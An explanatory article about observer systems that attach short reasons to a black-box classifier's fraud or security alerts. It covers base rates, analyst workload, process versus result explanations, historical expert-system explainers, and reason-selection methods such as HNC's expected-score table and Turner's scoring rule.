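# Explaining a black-box classifier's alerts with a separate observer system

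## Alerts, opaque classifiers and the system that explains them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to find card payments that may be fraudulent, companies to find intruders in network traffic, and hospitals to find signs of illness in scans and test results. These classifiers often need only two classes, "alert" and "no alert". An alert goes to a human analyst, who decides what to do about it.

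Many classifiers are black boxes, meaning that an analyst either cannot inspect how they work or cannot understand what the inspection shows. One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a second system, the observer, which takes the classifier's inputs and outputs and attaches a short reason to each alert. Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, described an observer for credit card fraud. In his example, the reason for an alert is that the card was used for two in-person purchases in the USA that day, followed by $1,700 of spending in another country. This is a result explanation, which links the alert to features of the case. A process explanation would instead retrace the computation that produced the alert.

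### Scores, thresholds and false alerts

Most classifiers compute a score before they assign a class. In fraud detection, the score is a number, say between 0 and 1, that rises as a case looks more like fraud. The classifier raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the bank or its supplier sets. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of fraud. Some classifiers output only the class, without a score.

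The example throughout is a hypothetical bank that handles 10,000 card transactions, 25 of which are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 100 transactions, and 20 of those are fraudulent.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Legitimate | 80 | 9,895 | 9,975 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

20% of the alerts are right (the classifier's precision), and the classifier catches 80% of the frauds (its recall). It classifies 9,915 of the 10,000 transactions correctly, an accuracy of 99.15%. Accuracy is a nearly worthless measure of quality here, because a program that never raised an alert would catch no frauds and still score 99.75%.

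Four alerts in five are false because fraud is rare. The classifier wrongly flags only 80 of 9,975 legitimate payments, about 0.8%. But there are 399 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate on the large group produces more alerts than a high success rate on the small group. Bayes' rule gives the same result from the rates alone:

P(fraud | alert) = (0.80 × 0.0025) / (0.80 × 0.0025 + 0.00802 × 0.9975) ≈ 0.20

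The 0.0025 in this formula is the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent. If fraud were ten times as common and the classifier no better, about 72% of its alerts would be right. At the actual base rate, the bank would have to cut the error rate on legitimate payments from 0.8% to 0.2% to make half of the alerts right.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a detector. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a computer security lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used the same kind of calculation to argue that an intrusion detection system is limited by its false alarm rate, not its ability to detect attacks. He added in a journal version,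 *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the required false alarm rate might be unattainable in some cases.

Measurements from a working security team support his argument. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed some 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to a successful attack. These figures do not apply directly to a bank or an ordinary company, because the centre runs a partly open research network with nine people on its security team, and from 2020 a router handled some alerts automatically. The alerts also came from hand-written rules rather than a learned model, but the base-rate problem is the same for both.

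Not all of the other 99.99% were mistakes. Yang and colleagues attributed at least 27% of the alerts to failed attacks and 49% to "benign triggers", events that correctly matched the rule but had a legitimate explanation. An observer can therefore give a true reason for a false alert. If the bank's classifier flags a customer for sudden spending abroad, for example, the observer may correctly cite that spending when the customer is simply on holiday.

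### The load on analysts

The people who handle security alerts usually work in a security operations centre, which watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Most figures on their workload for 2025 and 2026 come from surveys that security software vendors paid for. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners in North America for Crogl, which sells an AI platform to such teams. Organisations received 4,330 alerts a day on average and investigated 37% of them, according to CIO Dive. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) puts the number of staff responsible at seven. Vectra AI, another vendor, surveyed 1,450 professionals and found that daily alerts had fallen from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, with 63% left unaddressed, as Techzine reported. Teams in a survey for the security company Illumio spent 14.1 hours a week on false positives,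 according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025).

These averages imply that seven people who investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts get through about 229 each per day, or roughly one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. Yet a full investigation takes 70 minutes on average in the survey behind The Hacker News' *The State of AI in SOC 2025* (2025). At that pace, the seven people would finish 48 a day between them. Either most of the "investigations" are cursory, or a few very large organisations pull up the mean. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a vendor's survey of 250 people, provides some evidence for the second explanation, with a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000.

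The invented bank also has 100 alerts to review. At 70 minutes each, they would take about 117 hours, and 93 of those hours would be spent on honest customers. Fraud analysts may well be quicker than security analysts, but the same share of their time would go to honest customers.

### What an analyst does with an alert

The analyst first validates the alert, which means deciding whether it points to anything real. At the bank, the analyst opens the card's history, compares the flagged payment with earlier ones and perhaps telephones the customer, then blocks the card or lets the payment through. Security centres often divide the work into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier of analysts who sort incoming alerts, a second that investigates and escalates incidents, and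 a third that searches for threats no alert has revealed.

Validating an alert often depends on facts that the classifier never receives. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security centres about how they validate alerts. One team investigated a large flow of data to an outside company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another puzzled over strange network traffic from a security tool that colleagues had installed without telling them. In another case, a lack of traffic on a Friday turned out to reflect the customer's working week.

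The interviews also show that explaining an alert can save analysts time. One customer sold a piece of furniture described as a "drop table". Those words are also a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. An analyst who knows that those two words triggered the alarm can close it in seconds, but one who sees only "SQL injection" has to read the traffic, which encryption may make impossible.

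Participants in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues repeatedly described tools that gave either no reason for an alarm or a one-sentence description too general to use. They said that they then had to research the alarm themselves, that they lost trust in the tool, and that an ambiguous alarm could lead to no action at all. Turner similarly observes that fraud analysts often insist on knowing why an alert occurred, because an opaque one makes it difficult for them to proceed. Both works report experience, and neither includes measurements of how much time a reason would save or how many errors it would prevent.

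An analyst can also reach the right decision without knowing the cause of the alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases built from real alarms in their own systems, and asked them to say whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of the answers, but only 39% of their explanations named the root cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better explanations. The study covered only one centre and six cases, so the percentages could easily differ elsewhere, and Moosmann and colleagues do not generalise from them. Still, the gap is large, and it matters when an analyst must justify a decision to somebody else, such as a customer whose card has stopped working.

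### Three sources of opacity

A classifier can be opaque because it is complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or because the person concerned has no access to it.

Researchers discuss complexity more than any other problem. Turner notes that winning entries in machine learning competitions tend to have very large numbers of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A person can read these values but learn nothing from them. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, contrast such models with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose symbolic rules left a trace that developers could at least print out. They see no prospect of getting an intelligible trace of that kind from the activations inside a deep neural network.

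Trade secrecy can make a tool opaque even if its logic is as simple as the drop-table rule. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, three of whom named the black-box character of intrusion detection tools as a weakness. Few of their centres used machine learning, and the tools relied largely on signatures, which are fixed patterns to search for. One incident responder complained that "you don't know what logic they put inside", because it was proprietary.

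People can lack access to a classifier even when it is simple and nobody is keeping it secret. A bank may rent its scores from a supplier over the internet and receive only a number. An analyst may not have permission to open a model that a colleague in another department maintains. By the time an auditor asks about an alert, the bank may have replaced the version of the classifier that raised it and kept no copy.

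A court or a contract can end secrecy about a classifier, and a password or a good archive can provide access, but none of these makes it less complex. The same classifier may also be opaque to different people for different reasons. The supplier's engineers face only its complexity, the bank's analyst faces both complexity and secrecy, and the cardholder usually does not know that a classifier exists.

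### What the observer has to work with

An observer offers a way around these obstacles, but how much it can explain depends on its access to the classifier. At a minimum, it needs a log of past inputs and outputs, which for the bank is a file of 10,000 transactions with 100 marked as alerts. The observer can use this log to find what the flagged payments have in common. But if every large payment in the file was also foreign, it cannot determine from the log alone whether the classifier reacts to the amount or the country.

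The observer can settle this by submitting new cases of its own, such as the flagged payment with only the country changed, and recording whether the alert disappears. Turner's observer needs to be able to query the classifier at any input and draw samples of typical inputs, but the classifier need return only a class, not a score. The bank would have to run these queries on the same version of the classifier that raised the alert, without blocking a real customer's card.

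The widest access includes the classifier's internal states, such as its parameters and the intermediate values it computes to produce a score. Preece and colleagues distinguish methods that use these states from "purely post-hoc" methods, which do not. An observer is usually purely post-hoc, because secrecy and lack of access prevent it from using internal states.

The observer returns a reason, which is a short statement about the flagged case. It may be a simple rule like the one about spending abroad, a list of the features that counted most, a change that would have prevented the alert, or a similar earlier case. The observer doesn't change the alerts, so the bank's classifier still raises 100, of which 80 are false. The five frauds the classifier missed get no reason, because they raised no alert. Turner's method could explain a negative output just as well, but somebody would first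 have to suspect that the output was wrong.

### The readers of a reason

Preece and colleagues list six kinds of people who may want an explanation from an AI system, from those who build it to those whose data went into it. Three matter most for alerts: the person who acts on the output, the person the decision affects, and the examiner, such as an auditor or ombudsman.

The analyst has only minutes and needs something to check. An explanation such as "Two purchases at home, then $1,700 abroad" helps the analyst decide where to look in the card's history and what to ask on the phone. The explanation can be rough as long as it directs the analyst to the right evidence, because the analyst will review the case anyway.

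The cardholder reads the reason after the alert, often after a payment has been refused. Of the bank's 100 alerts, 80 concern honest cardholders, who want to know whether the bank made a mistake, how to contest it and how to keep it from happening again. A statement about a score or a threshold is of little use to them. The bank also has a motive to tell cardholders less than it tells its analyst, because an exact account of what triggers an alert would help a thief avoid triggering one.

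An auditor has little use for a single reason and needs to ask about the whole table. The auditor wants to know whether the 80 false alerts fall more heavily on some groups of customers than on others, what the five missed frauds had in common, and whether the reasons the bank gives match what the classifier actually responds to. A rough pointer that serves the analyst well may not match what the classifier responds to, and the analyst, who sees one alert at a time, would have no way to notice.

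## Explaining a result and explaining the process behind it

An analyst who asks why a payment raised an alert may want to know what computation the classifier carried out, what pattern in the classifier's behaviour the payment fits, or what about the payment suggests fraud. A process explanation answers the first question, and a result explanation answers the second or third. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

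In Turner's example, a card has purchases at home and large spending abroad. Suppose the bank's classifier consists of 500 decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests to a payment and moves the score slightly up or down.

| Question | A possible answer | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The 500 trees produced a score of 0.93, and the threshold is 0.90 | Read the classifier's internal values |
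| Behaviour | The classifier flags most cards with purchases at home and large spending abroad on the same day | Submit similar payments and count the alerts |
| Evidence | Payments like this one often turn out to be fraudulent | Compare them with confirmed frauds |

Suppose also that 30 of the bank's 10,000 payments follow this pattern. The classifier flags 27 of the 30, and 9 of those 27 are fraudulent, while the three it lets through are legitimate. With r standing for the pattern:

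P(alert | r) = 27/30 = 0.90

P(fraud | r) = 9/30 = 0.30

The 0.90 describes the classifier's behaviour and the 0.30 describes the evidence for fraud. Both are high compared with the overall rates, since the classifier flags only 1% of payments and only 0.25% of payments are fraudulent. An analyst who already has the alert should instead use the fraud rate among the 27 flagged payments, 9 of which are fraudulent. That rate is 33%, compared with 20% for the bank's alerts in general, so the reason adds evidence of fraud beyond the alert itself. None of these numbers shows how the classifier computes its result, because a program with no trees in it could flag the same 27 payments.

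The explanation "flagged because of large spending abroad after purchases at home" could answer any of the three questions. A developer might read it as describing what the program did, an auditor as describing what it tends to flag, and an analyst as grounds for suspecting theft.

### Expert systems that printed their rules

Early expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that specialists supply, explained their computation. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used such rules to diagnose infectious diseases and recommend drugs. According to *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), MYCIN could at first only print an English translation of the rule it was working on, as a debugging aid. Its developers then added a trace of the rules it used. Users could type WHY to see the rules that had led MYCIN to request information, or HOW to see the rules that had produced a conclusion. In an example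 from *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004), a user types HOW after MYCIN identifies an organism as pneumococcus, and MYCIN prints the rules behind the identification.

This was a real process explanation, since MYCIN had run the rules it printed. But Southwick lists several reasons why a rule trace is hard to use. Every user gets the same answer, whether a novice or the system's designer. The trace also contains the programmers' variable names and the non-medical rules they added for bookkeeping or speed. Lacave and Díez add that a long chain of rules rarely makes a coherent argument.

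When the researcher William Clancey tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, he found that the rules left out the medical reasons behind them. One rule said not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under seven. A trace could show that MYCIN had applied this rule, but not that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth, because its developers had never entered that fact. The program could therefore give a complete account of its computation without explaining to a doctor why its advice was sound.

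Southwick distinguishes three kinds of explanation that later systems offered, using the example of a broken-down car. A reasoning trace lists the observation that the engine spluttered and the rule connecting spluttering with the fuel filter. A strategic explanation gives the program's reason for checking the fuel system first, which is that the symptoms suggested a fault there. A deep explanation describes how a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. The first two are about the program, while the deep explanation is about the car and would be just as true if a mechanic had found the fault.

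Similarly, *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) uses "decision explanation" for an account of the steps in solving a problem and "world explanation" for an account of things outside the program, such as how the heart works. These correspond to the questions about computation and evidence, respectively. Neither term covers the question about behaviour, perhaps because people who could read a system's rules had little need to infer its patterns of behaviour from its outputs.

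### Wick and Thompson's separate explainer

In the late 1980s, Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed that a separate program should produce an expert system's explanations. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they argued that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained an expert system much better than the people who used it, because the explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps. They wrote that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that the reasoning did not use. Their approach distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows to its conclusion, from the line of explanation, which the explainer builds afterwards.

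Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, developed the idea further, and their prototype was a program named REX. Lacave and Díez describe how it worked:

1. The expert system solved the problem and passed on a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selected the clues that the explainer would receive.
3. The explainer searched its own body of knowledge for concepts that would justify those clues.
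4. Another module turned the result into English.

The explainer's task was to find a chain of causes from the input data to a conclusion that the expert system had already reached. Kühn and Birk (1993) report in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* that REX's users could set how closely the explanation followed the trace of the original reasoning, so an engineer and an end user could get different accounts of the same conclusion.

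A similar explainer at the bank might receive three clues about Turner's card: a purchase at home, a payment abroad soon afterwards, and a high score. It could add from its own knowledge that one person is unlikely to be in both places, so a thief may have copied the card. The classifier contains no concept of a copied card, so this step belongs only to the line of explanation, but the analyst would probably find it the most useful part.

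Wick gives two main reasons why this should serve end users better. If the expert system's method is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute one that the user can follow. Engineers also don't have to design the reasoning itself to be easy to explain. Wick also argues that human experts work in much the same way, remembering only part of how they solved a problem and filling in the rest from other knowledge, such as textbooks. He suggests that this freedom to fill in the gaps may be part of what makes human explanations good. That is plausible, but people could equally explain well in spite of remembering only part of what they did.

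Researchers took some time to accept that explanation was a task in its own right. Wick recalls heated discussion of this idea at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but most participants at a 1993 workshop supported it.

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues later objected on practical grounds, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, that a separate explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done. Their own expert system, which advised software engineers on security, filled in a second, simpler record for readers as it reasoned. The system represented the fact that a defence prevents some damage as a relation with five parts, including the defence's location and the kinds of damage that would defeat it. The record for readers kept only the defence and the damage. This gives a simple explanation that stays tied to the actual reasoning, but it requires changing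 the reasoning program. The bank can't do that with a classifier it rents, and an observer that sees only inputs and outputs doesn't even get the clues that REX received.

### Whether a reconstructed explanation deceives its user

Kühn and Birk took the idea further than Wick and Thompson with RIETO, a program that explained plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe without ever consulting a trace. In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO answers with a rule that cuts of a certain kind need a square insert of that size. The user then asks why the rule is valid and where it comes from, and RIETO names a basic textbook on lathe work. It could give the same answers about a plan that a person had drawn up. These answers are entirely about evidence, and nobody could learn from them how the planning program works.

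Kühn and Birk raise the objection that a convincing explanation may be of little use if there is no guarantee that the planning program used the same knowledge for this plan, or will use it for the next one. They accept this for developers, who need to verify that the program works correctly, but argue that an end user mainly needs to know whether the plan is good.

Kühn and Birk compare three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one the planning program produced, and the one the explainer's arguments support most. The explainer misleads the user if the plan it supports is far from the best one, and whether it matches the planning program's plan matters less. They think it reasonable to assume that the explainer will get closer to the best plan than the planning program does, since it examines one detail at a time and can use everything in the knowledge base, while the planning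 program has to ignore some of that knowledge to finish at all.

They assume this without measuring it, and their argument also depends on the explainer being able to disagree. RIETO can criticise a plan as well as support it, but an observer that must attach a supporting reason to every alert cannot. It will find something suspicious to say about the bank's 80 honest payments as well as the 20 fraudulent ones, so the analyst will be no better at telling them apart. Kühn and Birk's defence would apply at the bank only if the observer could report that it found little evidence of fraud.

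The part of the objection about future cases also applies more strongly to a bank. An analyst who sees alerts from the same classifier every day soon forms expectations about what it catches. Those expectations may be wrong if the reasons describe fraud in general rather than the classifier's behaviour. For instance, the analyst might assume that the classifier would catch any large payment abroad, and stop watching for such payments in the unflagged traffic.

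### Other names for the distinction

Lisa Anne Hendricks and other computer vision researchers distinguish "introspective explanations" from "justification explanations". An introspective explanation describes how a network arrived at its output, for example by naming the internal units that responded most strongly to a photograph of a bird. A justification explanation points to visible evidence that fits the output, such as the colour of the bird's head.

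Access to a network's internal states makes it possible to explain the network's process, but an explainer with that access can still produce only justifications. TechCentral.ie's *Google’s research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017) mentions a system from the University of California and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that explained image recognition in ordinary language. The system drew on the model's hidden state, but its developers said its explanations did not necessarily have to match the model's reasoning process. Somebody therefore still has to check that such explanations describe the process.

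*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explaining a model, which means making its whole logic understandable, from explaining an outcome, which means giving the reasons for one decision. This distinction is about scope and differs from the one between process and result. A common way to explain a whole model is to fit a surrogate, such as a short list of rules, that gives the same outputs. The list describes the model's behaviour across all cases but may have nothing in common with how the model computes its outputs.

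The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses similar words for another distinction. In its *What goes into an explanation?*, a "process-based" explanation shows that an organisation followed good governance practice when it designed and used an AI system. An "outcome-based" explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision. It can include how the model's variables and rules turned the inputs into an output, which is a process explanation in the sense used here. The bank would be giving a process-based explanation in the ICO's sense if it described how it chose its training data and who supervises the classifier, even if it said nothing about the computation behind any alert. A description of the path of Turner's payment through the 500 trees would be outcome-based.

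### Norvig's proposal and how people explain themselves

At an event in Sydney in June 2017, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, proposed training one system to get an answer and another to generate an explanation from the first system's input, TechCentral.ie reported. He defended the idea by saying cognitive psychologists had found that people, too, decide first and explain when asked, and that their explanation may not be the true one.

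Norvig's proposal does not specify what the second system should learn from. If its developers train it on reasons that fraud investigators wrote in old case files, it will learn what investigators regard as evidence of fraud. It could then produce a fluent reason for an alert without any information about why the classifier raised it. If they train it on the classifier's responses to many slightly altered payments, it will learn how the classifier behaves. Norvig recommended this kind of probing, but as a further check on the system rather than a source of explanations. He also wanted people to examine many decisions together, since someone refused a loan cannot tell from a single reason whether the lender was biased.

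The best-known source for his claim about people is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of experiments in which people explained their own responses. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered.

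Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that when people explain their own responses, they judge which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would. As evidence, they cited cases in which people who had only heard about an experiment named the same causes as its participants. They did not claim that such explanations are always wrong, since people will name the right cause when it is also a plausible one.

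Research on split-brain patients gives a more dramatic example. Surgeons have cut the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy, so an experimenter can show a picture to one half only. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. The patient then chose from a set of other pictures, pointing to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters knew that the snowy scene had prompted him to choose the shovel, but that picture had not reached the hemisphere that produced his answer.

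Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in people who had not had surgery, and named it choice blindness. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants usually failed to notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

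These experiments are striking because the experimenters controlled the real cause or choice and could compare it with the explanation. That control also limits what the experiments show. The split-brain patient had lost the connection that would have carried the information he needed. The switch in the photograph experiment shows that people can invent reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that their reasons for their actual choices are false, because nobody knows the true cause in those trials.

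Psychologists have also criticised the 1977 review. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called its coverage of earlier research selective and incomplete, and argued that its data could reflect demand characteristics, cues that suggest to participants how they should respond. It also rejected the comparison with outsiders as a confounded test. A participant and an outsider may well agree because the cause is obvious to both, so their agreement doesn't show whether the participant also had direct access to it. Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they meant. When these critics reanalysed one of the underlying studies, they found evidence of access.

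Enough of this research has held up to support a modest version of Norvig's premise, that people sometimes give sincere, sensible but false explanations of their own decisions. This doesn't justify accepting equally unreliable explanations from a machine. We accept a colleague's account of a decision partly because nothing better is available. We can't return an analyst to the moment before a decision, change one fact about the payment and see whether the decision changes. The bank can run that test on its classifier as often as it likes.

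### Three cases that test the definition

A result explanation only has to link an alert to features of the case, but "link" is too vague for some awkward examples.

In one such case, the classifier responds to something irrelevant while the observer cites sound evidence. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled animals as wolves solely because there was snow in the background. An observer trained on descriptions of wolves could explain the label on a real wolf in the snow by citing its muzzle and ears. This evidence would be accurate and relevant, but the classifier would still label a husky in the snow as a wolf. At the bank, the classifier might have learned to flag a terminal code that accompanied fraud in its training data. If Turner's payment carries that code, the observer may still cite the spending abroad.

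This reason correctly answers the question about evidence, but it is false as an answer about the classifier's behaviour. The bank could test this by resubmitting the payment without the foreign spending, and the alert would remain. Whether the reason is a good result explanation therefore depends on which question it is meant to answer. The analyst can use it to decide what to do about this payment, but would be wrong to conclude that the classifier is good at finding suspicious payments abroad.

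Conversely, a reason can be true of the classifier but poor evidence of fraud. Suppose a gang once used stolen cards at a chain of petrol stations, and the classifier learned to flag payments there. The police have since arrested the gang. Of 40 recent payments at the chain, the classifier flags 36, and only one of those is fraudulent. "The payment was made at this chain" is an accurate reason, because the same payment elsewhere would not have raised an alert. But only about 3% of the alerts with this reason are right, compared with 20% of the bank's alerts overall.

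The reason is true, but an analyst who reads it as evidence of fraud will become more suspicious when the figures justify less suspicion. An analyst who reads it as a description of the classifier's behaviour, and knows about the arrests, can close the alert quickly and tell the owner that the classifier is out of date. An alert screen could prevent the mistake by showing both what the classifier does and how often such alerts turn out to be fraud: "The system flags most payments at this chain. One of the last 36 such alerts was fraud."

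The remaining case is a surrogate that matches every output of the classifier but computes it differently. Suppose the classifier flags a payment if it is abroad and over $1,000. The surrogate clears a payment if it is domestic or no more than $1,000, and flags everything else. If every payment has a known country and amount, the two programs agree on all possible payments, although they apply different tests. The surrogate is therefore a false account of the classifier's computation, but it describes the classifier's behaviour perfectly, and the bank can use it to predict what would happen if any detail of a payment changed. Neither program shows whether large payments abroad are good evidence of fraud.

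A perfect match on the bank's log would be a much weaker result. If every large payment in the log was also foreign, a surrogate that used only the amount would match too, but it would fail on the first large domestic payment. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a surrogate imitates the black box, and a fidelity of 100% applies only to the cases tested.

Even the surrogate that agrees with the classifier on all complete payments can mispredict it when data is missing. Suppose a fault leaves the country blank on a payment of $1,700. The classifier raises no alert because the record doesn't show that the payment was made abroad, but the surrogate flags it because the record doesn't show that it was made at home. An engineer who wants to know how the classifier will handle such a fault has to test the classifier on blank fields or examine its computation.

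## How an observer selects one simple reason

Many statements are true of any flagged payment. It may have been made on a Tuesday, in a foreign currency, and for more than $50. An observer needs a procedure for picking one statement, and the procedure determines what the reason means. Two systems built with card fraud in mind use different procedures. HNC Software patented a table of average scores in the 1990s and used it in its fraud detector, Falcon. Turner's Model Explanation System, published in two workshop papers in 2015 and 2016, compares how often a statement is true of alerts with how often it is true of all other cases.

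### Changing one input at a time

An older approach is to change one feature of the case, run the classifier again and see how much the score changes. Klimasauskas described it for programmers in *Neural Nets Tell Why* in April 1991. In his example, a neural network gives a loan application a score of 0.3, and the lender approves applications at 0.5. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.40, and changing "rents" to "owns a home" lifts it only to 0.31. He concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal and high expenses a secondary one.

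Klimasauskas warned that such results hold only for that applicant. He also found that small changes to a feature have little effect unless the case is near a boundary where the output switches, so an important feature can look unimportant. He suggested increasing the change until the output moves.

Levey's *Neural network having expert system functionality*, an earlier HNC patent granted in 1995, uses a variation on this idea. It treats one value at a time as unknown, usually by substituting the average, and measures how much the output changes. In his example of an approved loan, the number of new accounts contributes most to the approval, and the age of the applicant's credit file counts against it. A full run of this small network uses 42 weights, but Levey's shortcut needs only six for each feature. An outside observer couldn't use the shortcut because it requires reading the network's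 weights.

In *Fast explanations of scored observations*, the patent that HNC filed in February 1996, Titan (1998) objects to methods that re-score altered cases. A network with 100 input variables would need 100 extra runs to explain one payment, or a million an hour at 10,000 payments an hour. Replacing one value at a time with an average also assumes that the network is effectively linear, meaning that each variable affects the score independently of the others. Titan also argues that the scores of altered cases can be highly unreliable guides when a payment is very different from those in the training data.

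### HNC's table of expected scores

Titan avoids extra runs by preparing a table in advance from past cases and their scores:

1. Take K past cases, preferably more than 1,000, and record the network's score for each.
2. For each input variable, sort the cases by their value and cut the list into at most M bins of at least K/M cases each. One version sets M at 20.
3. Calculate the mean score of the cases in each bin, which is the bin's expected score.
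4. Write a reason for each bin that may need one, such as "The amount of the transaction is too high."

Dividing the bank's 10,000 payments into 20 bins would put about 500 in each. Cases with the same value go in the same bin, so a variable with only a few values has fewer bins, and their sizes are unequal.

When a new payment arrives, the network scores it once. The program then finds the payment's bin for each variable j and calculates the distance between that bin's expected score, E, and the payment's actual score, S:

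D(j) = |E(j) − S|

The variable with the smallest distance supplies the main reason, and the next smallest supply secondary ones. Suppose the bank's classifier gives a payment a score of 0.93:

| Variable | Value | Expected score of its bin | Distance from 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount spent abroad that day | $1,900 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Type of shop | Electronics | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Time of day | 14:10 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

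The program would report the spending abroad. It stores each reason as a short code that points to a text in another table, so several bins can share a text. In Titan's sample table for the riskiness of a shop, the top two of five bins both have the code for a high-risk type of store. His sample screen displays a score of 699 with three reasons about the transaction amount, previous transaction amounts and the location.

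FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* calls this part of Falcon the Reason Reporter. FICO, which took over HNC and its patents, was still promoting the method more than two decades after the patent filing. It has also compared the method's reasons with those from LIME, a newer method.

The distance measures how well one fact alone would have predicted the score. At the bank, the bin with the highest expected score nearly always has the smallest distance. Only 100 of the 10,000 payments raise alerts, so at least 400 of the 500 payments in any bin scored below the threshold, and the bin's average will normally be well below the score of an alert. Two payments that fall into the same bins therefore get the same reasons in the same order, even if one scored 0.91 and the other 0.99.

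If the bank followed Titan's suggestion and supplied reasons only for bins whose expected score exceeds the alert threshold, most alerts would have no reason, because few if any bins would average more than 0.90. The bank would have to use a lower cutoff or build the table from a log with a much larger share of fraud.

If the bank later learns which payments were fraudulent, it can compare each bin's expected score with the actual outcomes. Titan's remedy for a large gap is to use fewer bins or more cases. But a gap could also mean the classifier is out of date, like the one that kept flagging petrol stations after the arrests, and new bins would not fix that.

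A more serious weakness is that the table treats each variable separately. Suppose a classifier scores a payment at 0.95 if it repeats the exact amount of the card's previous payment and at 0.05 otherwise. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are repeats, spread evenly over all amounts. Each bin for the amount or the previous amount has five repeats among its 500 payments and an expected score of 0.059. If 60 of the repeats happen to be at petrol stations, which account for 500 payments, the petrol station bin has an expected score of 0.158. The program would give "petrol station" as the main reason for those 60 alerts, although the classifier ignores the type of shop. A later patent application, *Attributing Reasons To Predictive Model Scores*, instead ranks variables or combinations of them by a statistic that measures their relevance to the score.

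### Turner's score

Turner's system starts with a fixed set of yes-or-no statements that its designer considers simple enough. It has no other measure of simplicity, so a long statement in the set competes on equal terms with a short one. When the classifier flags a case, the system discards every statement that is false of that case. From the rest, it picks the statement E with the highest score:

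S(E) = P(E | alert) − P(E | no alert)

This is the share of alerts for which the statement is true, minus the share of other cases for which it is true.

Take a new log from the bank, again with 10,000 cases and 100 alerts. This time each case is one card's activity on one day, and the set has three statements:

| Statement | True of alerts (out of 100) | True of other cases (out of 9,900) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
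| Over $1,700 spent abroad | 70 | 198 | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 |
| Two or more in-person purchases at home | 90 | 4,950 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Both | 65 | 50 | 0.65 − 0.005 ≈ 0.645 |

Suppose the classifier flags a card with three purchases at home and $1,900 spent abroad. All three statements are true of the card, and the system reports "over $1,700 spent abroad" because that statement has the highest score.

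The observer gives the same reason for all 70 alerts that satisfy it. Another 25 alerts involve at least two purchases at home but not the spending abroad, so the observer gives the purchases as the reason. This is a poor reason because half of all unflagged cards satisfy it too. The bank could warn analysts by displaying S next to the reason.

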